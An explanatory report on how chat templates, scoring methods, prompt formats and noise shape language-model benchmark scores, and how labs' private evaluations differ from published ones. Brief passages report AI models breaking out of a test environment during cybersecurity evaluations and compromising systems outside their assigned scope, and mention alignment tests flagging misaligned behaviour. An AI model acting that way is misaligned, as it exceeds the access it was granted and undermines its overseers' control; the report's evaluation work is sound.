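# Chat templates, public benchmarks and private lab evaluations: how publication shapes what gets measured

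## What a chat template is and how public and private tests differ

A chat template is the rule that turns the separate messages of a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that a language model reads. Tokens are mostly words and pieces of words. Special markers in the sequence show where each message starts, who it is from and where it ends. Different model families use different templates, and developers of open models release the template with the weights.

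Chat templates matter for evaluation because most benchmark scores in a launch announcement, the percentages on tests of science, mathematics or programming, come from a model whose input is formatted with one. Developers also run tests whose results they don't publish, sometimes in other formats and on other versions of the model. It is an open question whether publication itself makes the public and private scores differ.

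### From continuing text to taking turns

A chatbot is still a program that continues text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind the most common library for running open models, treats this as central: whether or not the model was trained for chat, it assigns probabilities to the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats.

A base model has had only the first phase of training, on a huge body of ordinary text, and it produces a plausible continuation of whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there it continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some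 facts about the calendar.

The model learns that notion in post-training. Developers pass example conversations through the template and train the model on the resulting sequences, usually counting only its errors on the assistant's words and on the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Training on that end marker teaches the model to stop, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. Before post-training, the markers mean nothing to the model. For the two Laguna coding models, the developers added new markers with random internal values and left them untouched until post-training began. In the larger model, the mismatch between these values and those of ordinary tokens then destabilised training, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The developers fixed this by starting each marker from the average of the ordinary tokens that spell it, then running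 a short warm-up.

Lambert includes an exercise that shows the change in a small model. At step zero, the model's output rambles, repeats the prompt and contains malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, the model answers the same prompts briefly and stops where it should.

The model learns one particular convention. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built on the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that swapping the markers would make either model drastically worse. Sebastian Raschka lists the usual symptoms of a mismatch: the model echoes the user, writes both sides of the conversation or ignores the system message. An easy request may still get a sensible answer, so the mistake is easy to miss.

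### One question, two renderings

Suppose a benchmark asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and offers four options. For a base model, an evaluator typically writes something like a page from an answer book and leaves the last answer blank:

> The following are multiple-choice questions with answers. Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. Answer: B. Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? (A) Oxygen (B) Argon (C) Nitrogen (D) Carbon dioxide. Answer:

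The solved question about Mercury sets a pattern that makes a single letter by far the most natural continuation. Real prompts often include five such examples.

For a post-trained model, the same question goes through the template. The rendered sequence starts with a system turn containing an instruction such as "reply with the letter of the correct option", followed by a user turn containing the question and its four options. Markers open and close each of these turns. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In many formats, a model without this final marker may carry on writing the user's message.

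Worked examples are optional here, since post-training has already taught the model to answer questions. If an evaluator includes them with the template switched on, the widely used open-source program lm-evaluation-harness turns each example into a past exchange, with the question in a user turn and the letter in an assistant turn, unless the evaluator turns this setting off. The program's *Chat Templates* page explains that it also drops the space it would otherwise put before the answer, because the template handles spacing.

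Some studies use both plain-text and chat-template prompts. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave base models a statement to complete and instruction-tuned models a direct question, formatted with the model's chat template if it had one.

Wrapping an old prompt in new markers does not make it a good fit, though. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) objects to the standard chat version of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, because its prompt keeps a cue to think step by step from base-model prompting. The Qwen models under test reason inside a dedicated block, which the prompt gives them no way to use.

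### What the template carries and what it leaves out

A simple template only marks roles. A current one is a small program, and it makes decisions that can bear on a score.

A chat template may insert a default system prompt when the user has written none. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models had a default prompt naming the model and its maker, which Qwen-3 dropped. The template may also turn on or off the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Turning it off in Qwen-3 makes the template start the reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model continues as though it had finished thinking. The template also needs places in the sequence for definitions of tools the model can call and for the results those tools return.

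Developers disagree about what to do with reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two models with downloadable weights, tells users to remove it. Qwen-3's template removes reasoning from before the latest real user message but keeps it through a chain of tool calls. The Laguna developers left all of it in place during training. Moonshot's guide to its Kimi K3 model tells users to send back earlier assistant messages in full. An evaluator who applies one model's policy to another in a many-step test gives it a kind of history it wasn't trained on.

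The template is only one part of the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that affects a score. Sebastian Raschka usefully distinguishes the system prompt, which is content, from the template, which is how that content is encoded. Changing the template may move every boundary between messages, while changing the system prompt changes one instruction.

Chat templates and evaluation settings sometimes overlap. OpenAI's format sets the reasoning level with a few words in the system prompt, and for its "Think Max" mode, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds an instruction there to be as thorough as possible. The template carries these settings, but the evaluator chooses them separately, and their effect can be large. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition without tools, OpenAI reports 50.4% for gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort and 92.5% at high, with the same weights and format.

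Further from the template lie the sampling settings (how much randomness goes into picking each token), the grader and the harness, the software that feeds in the questions, runs any tools and collects the answers. Even a simple benchmark leaves room here. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions that came with its own evaluation code, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that practitioners usually write their own version instead. (The "template" in Epoch's account of that benchmark is the wording of the request, which is a different object from a chat template.)

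People who use a commercial model over the internet see little of its chat template, because the provider applies it to their input and may remove traces of it from the output. In *Chat Templates*, asimovaddendum complains that the largest developers document their templates poorly.

### Two ways to mark an answer

Once the model has the question, an evaluator can get a mark out of it by two quite different routes.

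The older route never lets the model write anything. The evaluator appends each option to the prompt in turn and reads off how probable the model finds it. In the version that *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses for open models, the score of an option y, made of n tokens and following a prompt x, is in essence

score(y) = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

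and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by length matters because each added token makes the sum more negative. Take a one-token option with probability 0.1 and a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.3. The raw sums are about −2.3 and −3.6, so the short option wins. The averages are −2.3 and −1.2, and the long one wins. Neither rule is obviously right, which is a weakness of the method. An evaluator can sidestep most of it by comparing only the probabilities of the letters A to D.

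Likelihood scoring takes little compute, involves no random sampling, and gives a signal even for models too weak to answer properly. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models, uses a related method for small trial models that would score at chance on an ordinary exam. It measures how improbable the correct answer is, based on the probabilities the model assigns, and divides that by the answer's length in bytes. The resulting figure falls as training choices improve.

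The other method is to let the model write a response and then grade the text. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, lets the model reason however it likes but requires it to put its final letter inside an answer tag, so that a program can extract it. A model that knows the answer can lose the mark if it gets the tag wrong. *INCLUDE-2.0* acknowledges that this mixes knowledge with instruction-following, but argues that any modern model should manage the format.

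Generated answers became the norm for post-trained models for both principled and practical reasons. Lambert stresses that generation mirrors how people use the models. The case is stronger for reasoning models, because the probability of a letter straight after the question is measured before the model has worked anything out. Generation is also often the only option, since several commercial models do not expose the probabilities and lm-evaluation-harness cannot do likelihood scoring through the usual chat interfaces. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore scores open models by likelihood and closed ones by their written answers, so a comparison between the two groups also compares two scoring methods.

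According to *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), the older method is still the default in common evaluation code, and papers often omit which of the two methods they used.

### Public and private, on three axes

Public and private tests can differ in at least three ways: whether the questions are secret, whether anyone publishes the score, and which configuration the evaluator runs. This report defines the terms by whether scores are published. A public benchmark is a named test whose scores developers publish and outsiders compare, even if nobody outside can read the questions. A private test suite is one that a developer runs for its own decisions, with no duty to publish. Question secrecy and configuration can vary freely within either kind.

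The score a company publishes when it launches a model usually comes from testing a post-trained model in its chat template on public questions. For example, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with reasoning set to high and the default system prompt. Published scores can also come from base models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 90.1% on MMLU for its largest base model, prompted with five worked examples in DeepSeek's own evaluation framework. Although the two scores are only 0.1 percentage points apart, they come from different kinds of model doing different tasks.

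A private evaluation can also publish its scores while keeping its questions secret. Lambert cites the leaderboard of the data company Scale AI as an example.

Developers can also use public questions for private purposes. The Olmo 3 developers assembled a large suite of existing benchmarks to guide decisions about training data, and most scores from this work matter only to the people choosing between trial models. They also set aside four public benchmarks and did not run their model on them until after its release. Anyone could read those questions, so the separation depends on the developers' restraint.

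Some suites are used both to guide a model's training privately and to report its results publicly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) publishes scores on KS-Eval, a Korean-centred suite of 1,800 items, and explains that the developers also study the model's failures on it, build training data in response and then test again.

For the most private tests, labs keep both the questions and the scores to themselves. Lambert writes that each frontier lab has built or bought many evaluations the public cannot see. The private materials he mentions include datasets for estimating how well a larger model will predict text. This measurement doesn't require a conversation, so it doesn't need a chat template.

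The third axis can matter as much as secrecy. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company built a new test of how readily its models compromise systems outside their assigned scope. In preliminary runs, the measured tendency could be over 100 times lower with the production harness and system prompt than in the research setup. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites this result but cautions that it holds for that one evaluation. An outsider who saw only one of the two figures would have a badly incomplete idea of the model's behavior.

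The hypothesis is that, because outsiders compare published scores, developers have an incentive to choose the exact setup that produces the score and to train the model for it. For most headline scores, that setup is a post-trained model inside its chat template. Published scores should therefore overstate what the same model can do on tests without this incentive, especially tests that use other formats or questions nobody could prepare for.

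Private tests often use the chat template too. A lab uses it when it serves two candidate models to real users and compares the responses, or when it checks a reasoning model's written answers partway through post-training. Public and private tests therefore differ mainly in who sees the score and what depends on it. No published study appears to test the hypothesis directly, and the case for it draws on several related lines of research. If a lab ran one finished model twice on the same questions with the same settings, once for an internal meeting and once for a launch post, the scores would match, apart from some noise. Any effect of publication must come earlier, when someone decides what to train for, which version to release and which settings to report.

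## How the chat template changes a benchmark score

The dataset stores the earlier question about the Earth's atmosphere as a line of text, four options and the answer key D. To score a model on it, an evaluator has to format the question as a prompt, perhaps with solved examples in front, collect the model's response, and decide whether it counts as D. A model that can identify the gas as nitrogen can still lose the mark at any of these steps, and the chat template can make this more or less likely.

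### Between the question and the mark

The simplest effect of a chat template is to give a post-trained model a familiar format. Without the usual markers, the model is more likely to treat a prompt as a document to continue. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) reports results for seven open chat models on IFEval, with and without their templates. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or replying in JSON. All seven models scored higher with the template. Zephyr-7B gained 39 points, though it still came last, and the margins of error were only about three to four points. But IFEval measures how well chat models follow instructions, so it is one of the benchmarks most likely to show a gain from a template. According to the article, the result probably won't carry over to every benchmark.

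Programming tests can show an even larger gap. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* generally found little difference between the two formats, but on HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions, Qwen3 32B scored 37% on plain text and 88% in chat format, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 66% and 78%. A model that can write a function in one format can presumably write it in the other, so Qwen probably lost most of the 51 points on replies that the grader couldn't run.

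The native format isn't always better, though. *CaLLM* (2026) compares Gemma 3's native chat format with a generic instruction layout from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. On one collection of tasks, the generic layout did at least as well on every task, with a mean score of 0.31 against 0.21. The native format trailed by the most on tasks where the output had to follow a strict structure, such as code completion. On another collection, the two formats tied overall because losses on free-form writing cancelled out gains on classification.

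A model's score can also depend on whether solved examples sit above the question in the same message or in earlier chat turns. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tries both placements on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 school science questions, with four wordings of the instruction. Llama-3.2-3B scored 88% without examples. With two examples pasted above the question, it scored between 75% and 78% under three of the wordings and 37% under the fourth. Moving the same examples into chat turns brought it to about 89% under all four, a gain of up to 52 points. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B also improved, from between 27% and 59% with pasted examples to between 72% and 74% with chat turns. Falcon3-3B scored about 88% either way.

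A likely reason is that a user turn in the training data usually holds one request, so a turn with three questions and two answers is unusual input for a small model. Stronger models seem to handle both layouts. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for evaluating Chinese-language models, compared the same two layouts and found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT were not sensitive to the difference.

The format of the conversation history can also change scores in tests where a model calls tools over several turns. An evaluator can keep each message in its own turn or paste the whole history, including tool results, into one user message. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that separate turns raised scores by about 6% to 8% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. All three models tested were Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so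 the effect on larger models is unclear.

The template can determine whether a model reasons before it answers, as with the empty reasoning block in Qwen-3. Even where the template permits reasoning, a limit on reply length may cut it short. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this limit on Qwen3-32B, using mathematics questions in plain text with thinking mode off. On the hardest questions, the model scored 5.6% with a limit of 50 tokens, and three quarters of its replies contained no final answer. With 1,024 tokens it scored 37.0%. On the easiest questions, which need less working, the same change raised the score from 63.2% to 71.6%. A template that makes a model explain itself first should therefore raise scores when the limit is high and lower them when it is low.

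Finally, the score depends on the program that looks for the answer. Lambert notes that format-independent evaluation is rare and takes a lot of tinkering. Westerhoff and colleagues reused a prompt from earlier work that asked for the final answer in a box, with the word ANSWER as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B put the word ANSWER in the box in 44% of its replies. Adding one solved example, the sum 1+1, almost eliminated the error and raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%. Neither version used a chat template, so a careless comparison of templates could easily show a difference this large that the templates didn't cause.

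### Twenty-six setups, none of them a template

Parupudi's *There Is No Neutral Harness*, the most detailed recent study of how setup affects a benchmark score, doesn't vary the chat template. Parupudi gave the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 open instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. A thousand questions each came from ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and MMLU, and 679 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Parupudi recorded whether each model answered each question correctly under each of 26 configurations. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain differences in score between configurations.

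In 24 of the configurations the model writes its answer. These combine six orders of the options with four prompts:

- options labelled with letters and full stops
- options labelled with letters in parentheses
- options labelled with digits
- lettered options with an instruction to read carefully and pick the single best choice.

The remaining two configurations do not show the model a list of options. Both use length-averaged likelihood scoring, and they differ only in whether the word "Question" comes first. None of the 26 configurations turns a chat template on or off, and Parupudi does not report whether the prompts went through one. The study therefore measures how much other parts of the setup can change a score, which gives a scale for comparing any claimed effect of templates.

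The model gemma4-31b scored 31% in its worst configuration and 89% in its best. Even the score of the steadiest model, mixtral-8x7b, varied by more than 18 points. Parupudi used the plain-letter prompt with the options in their original order as the reference. Of the questions a model answered correctly in that configuration, it got 85% wrong, on average, in at least one other. No model answered more than 21.5% of the questions correctly in all 26 configurations.

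The scoring method lowered accuracy the most. Average accuracy in the reference configuration was about 75%. It fell to 60% when a question counted only if the model got it right under all six option orders, to 40% when the model had to be right under all four written-answer prompts, and to 31% when it had to be right under both written and likelihood scoring. Evaluators who fix the order of the options but not the scoring method control only the smaller effect.

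The ranking changes as well. A typical change of configuration reversed the order of about 29% of all pairs of models. gemma4-31b came first in 16 configurations and qwen3-14b in 8, and which of them won depended heavily on the labels. gemma4-31b always won with plain or parenthesised letters and qwen3-14b always won with digits, by at least 91 questions each time. Under the longer instruction, they traded first place as the option order changed. llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b each came first in one of the two likelihood configurations, by only one and three questions respectively, although mixtral-8x7b was eleventh of twelve in the reference ranking. A reader who thinks likelihood scoring doesn't belong in a test of chat models can exclude those two configurations, which leaves two possible winners instead of four.

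Parupudi finds that neighbouring models in the ranking tie on the questions that both answer stably, and that unstable questions account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours. This is less surprising given that a stable question separates two models only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26. Each pair also has only 72 to 336 questions that are stable for both. Parupudi acknowledges that the sample is small and does not argue that the models are equally capable. Parupudi also finds that the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones are somewhat more likely to be unstable, with a correlation of 0.28. Evaluators who shorten a benchmark by keeping only those questions may therefore be making its ranking more fragile.

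It is hard to tell how much these scores reflect the models' knowledge. The models could write only eight tokens, and the parser accepted only an isolated letter or digit. The best score with digit labels was 63%, against 89% with plain letters. Labelling the options 1 to 4 surely doesn't remove that much knowledge of science and history, so many of the lost marks were probably replies that the parser couldn't read. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. The parser for letters also capitalises the reply before searching it, so the word "a" in a sentence could be read as option A. A chat template might well change how often a model replies with a sentence instead of a letter, but this study can't show that.

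The results also apply only to four-option questions. The reference order happens to put the correct answer first on every TruthfulQA question. Without that benchmark, the main findings hold, but the number of models that can rank first drops from four to three.

### Six models that scored lower with the template

Westerhoff and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with and without the chat template. They needed a fair baseline for their study of whether a model does better when it skips or repeats some of its layers. They used 200 questions from a pool of school and competition mathematics and kept the wording and the solved example fixed. All six models were less accurate with the template.

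The last two columns below come from a larger run of 10,000 questions in the same paper. In the chat version of that run, the solved example was an earlier exchange between user and assistant.

| Model | Plain text, 200 questions | Chat template, 200 questions | Change in points | Plain text, 10,000 questions | Example as chat turns, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | −15.5 | 19.3% | 13.2% |
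| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | −2.0 | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | −7.5 | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | −0.5 | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | −39.0 | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | −18.0 | 19.2% | 18.8% |

The small losses mean little, since half a point is one question out of 200 and two points is four. The template's markers are only one possible explanation for the large losses. Replies were limited to 50 tokens, thinking was off, and only an answer in a box counted. The limit was too tight for Qwen3-32B even without the template, and in the larger run 39% of its plain-text replies had no box. The two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen1.5-MoE also received a system message along with the template, so the markers were not the only change to their prompts.

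The position of the solved example may matter more than the template. The ablation put the example and the real question in one message. When the example is presented as an earlier exchange instead, LLaMA-3.2-3B's loss shrinks from 18 points to 0.4, and Qwen3-32B gains almost 17 points. The wording of the request and the grading code also changed, so this second comparison is not clean either. Still, the result for the largest model reverses when the example moves, which makes it poor evidence for a general rule about templates.

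The limit on reply length can also determine whether the template raises or lowers a score. With the placeholder prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, in plain text and 40.1% with the template. Without the template, the model started to reason and ran out of tokens, but with the template it often boxed an answer before reaching the limit. When Westerhoff and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens, the model scored 89.8% in plain text and 83.3% with the template.

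Westerhoff and colleagues left the template out of their main experiments, which was reasonable for their purpose. But the ablation mostly measures whether a model can produce a boxed number within 50 tokens. On a separate set of competition problems, the template raised Qwen3-8B's score slightly at two of five difficulty levels and lowered it at the other three.

### A leaderboard changes its format

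Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had to decide how to prompt thousands of models. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the launch post for its second version, explains why the leaderboard began. A team at Hugging Face had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible, often because developers had optimised the prompts or the setup to raise their own models' scores. Hugging Face started the leaderboard to ask every model the same questions in exactly the same way.

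At first, the leaderboard used plain prompts for every model. In *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, a user called winddude asked how it handled chat models, and the maintainers replied that they ran them exactly like the others, for reproducibility. A follow-up comment objected that this might be unfair to models trained with special tags, which the maintainers called a known limitation. They had added chat templates by September 2024, according to an update to the Towards Data Science article.

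In the leaderboard forum thread *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll complained that a model based on Qwen2.5-7B had scored much lower when rerun with the chat template on, and asked, "Can we undo this?" The maintainers answered that they expected to test the model with a chat template because it came with one. They also admitted that their system kept only the latest run, whichever format it used, and said they planned to list runs with and without the template separately.

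The complaint contains no figures and concerns one model, but it shows a conflict between two reasonable ideas of fairness. Giving every model identical text disadvantages those trained on a particular format, while using each model's own template means that different model families get slightly different prompts. The complaint also shows how a public score can influence the choice of format, since the submitter wanted the one that scored higher rather than the one people would use with the model, which the maintainers preferred. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

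### Which models and tasks it matters for

Epoch AI found much smaller effects when it ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores stayed between 74% and 80%. Four popular code libraries that Epoch compared differ in whether their prompts for this benchmark include an instruction to think step by step and whether they prescribe an exact last line, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

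That six-point spread is not statistically significant. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points is 12 questions, and the margin of error on a single run at 77% is about six points either way. Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated one implementation. Noise could still mask a real effect of two or three points. Epoch also varied the wording and the temperature but did not remove the template, so its results don't show what would happen without it. Still, they show nothing like the swings of 40 or 50 points in the studies of smaller models. Epoch thinks that prompts usually matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, though this was not always true, and that the surrounding software still matters a great deal in agentic tests.

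Together these results suggest that the template matters most for small or older open models, and for tests that leave little room for error in the reply. These include tests with short length limits, strict answer formats or solved examples pasted into one message, coding tests that expect the model to continue a file, and tool-use tests with a long history. The template matters less when a model has thousands of tokens to work in and only has to report a letter at the end. Base models are a separate case, and some Qwen base models do best on mathematics without a template.

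An outside evaluator usually can't switch off a commercial model's chat template. A wrong template is more likely with open models that other companies host. Epoch lists outdated chat templates among the reasons a hosted model may score lower than its developer reported. A developer who knows the right format can therefore get a higher score than an outside evaluator with the same weights.

The better format varies by model and by task, so neither is a neutral default. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of French and English models, notes that some instruction-tuned models did better on certain tasks without their chat templates. It therefore tests every model both ways on each task and reports the higher score. This is meant to avoid penalising a model for a mismatch in format, but it also gives every model two attempts at each test.

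## What developers test in private and why

The Gaperon developers tested every model in the format that suited it better because they wanted a fair comparison with other people's models. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model will spend the next weeks of training on the winner, so it needs a test that ranks the two correctly, in whatever format does that best.

Developers test a model in plain text at first, then with the chat template, and finally as part of the whole product. Olmo 3 is the best documented case because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, published many of its intermediate results. Outsiders learn about testing at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly from system cards, the long reports on safety and capability released with each new model, and from what people in the field say.

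### Before there is an assistant

In the simplest private test, the developer measures how well a base model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. The usual measure is the loss. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁)]

and lower is better. This is the length-averaged likelihood score from multiple-choice tests with the sign reversed, applied to a whole document of plain text.

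Loss tends to fall smoothly as models and their training runs grow, so a developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a model that it can afford to train only once. Lambert cites the forecasts in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as an example. Keeping the test text secret makes these estimates more reliable. If copies leak into the training data, the model partly memorizes them, the measured loss comes out too low, and the company may spend a large budget on a model that performs worse than expected.

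The loss on a set of documents doesn't show whether a model is getting better at medicine or programming, so developers also use benchmark questions at this stage. *Olmo 3* chose its pretraining mixture of web pages, code and academic papers by training many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, with about five models for every data source in the comparison. It then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions, used regression to predict the results of untried mixtures, and picked the mixture with the best predicted average.

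That choice applied to a run of almost 6 trillion tokens. At the developers' assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the main pretraining run of the larger model cost almost $2 million. If the small-model results had made a mixture look better than it was, the institute would have spent that money on a worse model.

The developers also kept exam-style questions and chat transcripts out of this stage. There is too little of this material to matter among trillions of tokens, and its disproportionate effect on benchmark scores would have made the other sources harder to judge. They added such data in midtraining, a shorter stage aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. There they judged candidate mixtures both on the base model's scores and on how well the model responded to post-training.

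### Telling two runs apart

Many of these decisions depend on differences of a point or two, which chance can easily produce. *Olmo 3* measured this variation by running 14 models three times on each benchmark in its post-training suite and averaging the standard deviations, which measure how far a typical run strays from the mean. The average was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU. The weights and settings stayed the same between runs, so most of the variation probably comes from the random choice of tokens.

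Suppose version B of a model really is one point better than version A, and the developer runs each once. The noise in the difference between two runs is √2 times the noise in one run, or about 2.1 points on GPQA. If the noise follows a bell curve, version A scores higher almost a third of the time. The last column below gives this probability for other benchmarks in the suite.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of one run, in points | Chance that the worse version wins |
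|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 32% |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 21% |
| AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts | 0.54 | 10% |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| MMLU | 0.22 | under 0.1% |

A developer who settled every choice with one run of GPQA would get a lot of them wrong and never find out which.

Much of the difference comes from the number of questions. GPQA Diamond is small enough that one question is worth about half a point, as *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) points out, while MMLU is far larger. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern over five runs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.14 on MMLU-Pro. The usual margin of error for GPQA Diamond, about six points either way, is larger because it also includes the variation expected from a different sample of questions. Much of that uncertainty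 cancels out when developers compare two versions of a model on the same questions.

Developers can reduce noise by running a test repeatedly and averaging the scores. Lambert says in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture based on his textbook, that ten runs moved the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from the noisiest group in the Olmo suite to the steadiest. But noise falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so making GPQA as steady as MMLU would take about 45 runs of each version. Evaluation already took 10% to 20% of the compute budget while the Olmo developers worked out their post-training recipe on the smaller model. Lambert also cites an estimate of more than $100,000 for one thorough run of a modern suite of tests in which a model acts as an agent.

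A test with little noise can still be useless for a particular decision. Over the three stages of post-training for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the MMLU score barely changed (85.3%, 85.2%, 85.4%), while the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 37.0% to 47.6%. To be useful, a test must show differences between models that are large relative to its noise. For their pretraining tests, the developers estimated the noise from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and the differences from ten outside models of similar scale. They then dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ, on which models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one.

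These figures understate the problem when testing a training method, because a second training run with the same method gives a slightly different model. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate that a check with one random seed would mistake about one useless change in seven for an improvement. The estimate is based on 693 runs of unchanged code on a benchmark about speeding up the training of a small model. At that rate, a team that tried 70 useless ideas would keep about ten of them and carry them into every later model.

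### Choosing a checkpoint

Once post-training begins, the developer tests the model as an assistant. In the *Olmo 3* suite for this stage, the model gets no solved examples and may write up to 32,768 tokens, and its reasoning is removed before the answer is graded. For the first stage of post-training, the developers trained four copies of the larger model at different learning rates, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging models and confirming the checkpoint. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning built on the result, so a lucky score could have led the developers to start those stages from a weaker model.

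The choice usually involves trade-offs between benchmarks. After releasing the model, the developers continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Its score rose by 20 points on IFBench and almost 6 on AIME 2025, but fell by 5 on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the quality of chat replies. GPQA fell from 58.1% to 56.7%, which could easily be noise, and another table in the same paper gives the newer model 57.5%. Preferring the newer model meant judging that the gains in instruction-following and mathematics were worth the loss in chat.

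Closed developers make similar choices but publish less about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes snapshots of the model during training and keeps different versions of it, including one without safeguards. Unless the card states otherwise, its scores come from the final snapshots, so readers mostly don't see the scores that led Anthropic to those snapshots.

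### Coding and research inside the company

AI companies use their own models heavily, and some private tests determine what staff may do with a new one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before letting employees use the model widely as a coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also ran the model through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

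This test uses a large sample of the work OpenAI actually wants done, which a public benchmark can't easily offer. The company also has a direct reason to want a correct result, because its own code and systems are the first to be harmed if the simulation makes a model look better behaved than it is.

Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house. Its measures of how much a model speeds up AI research include a test called CoBench, and it has its own benchmarks for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. An inflated result on an AI research test could lead managers to give the model research it can't do, or to plan for progress that doesn't arrive. It could also wrongly place the model above a risk threshold.

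A developer must also decide which version of a model to test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what the model can do and Fable to find out what ordinary users will get. OpenAI similarly runs its Production Benchmarks, a private set of difficult conversations modelled on real use, without the released model's system-level safeguards to check the behavior of the model itself.

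Some private measures are close copies of public ones. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. A day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the name the document used for this version to distinguish it from the public leaderboard.

Long tasks make the noise problem worse. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of extended research and engineering tasks, gave 11 frontier models three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores and varied less than half as much between attempts as the other models in the top five. For the less consistent models, one attempt was an unreliable measure of performance. A company that tests a new model on a few week-long projects, once each, may learn very little about whether the model has improved.

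### Trials on real users

Near the end of development, the developer can have people try the model. In an A/B test, the company serves two versions to different users, or shows one user both, and compares the responses. Lambert writes that labs rely heavily on human judgments of this kind after post-training. The model runs in its deployed configuration or something close to it, with the chat template, the product's system prompt and its safeguards in place. The result can decide which version ships, so a falsely high score can lead the company to release a model that users like less. A short trial may also favor a version with a pleasant manner that people tire of later.

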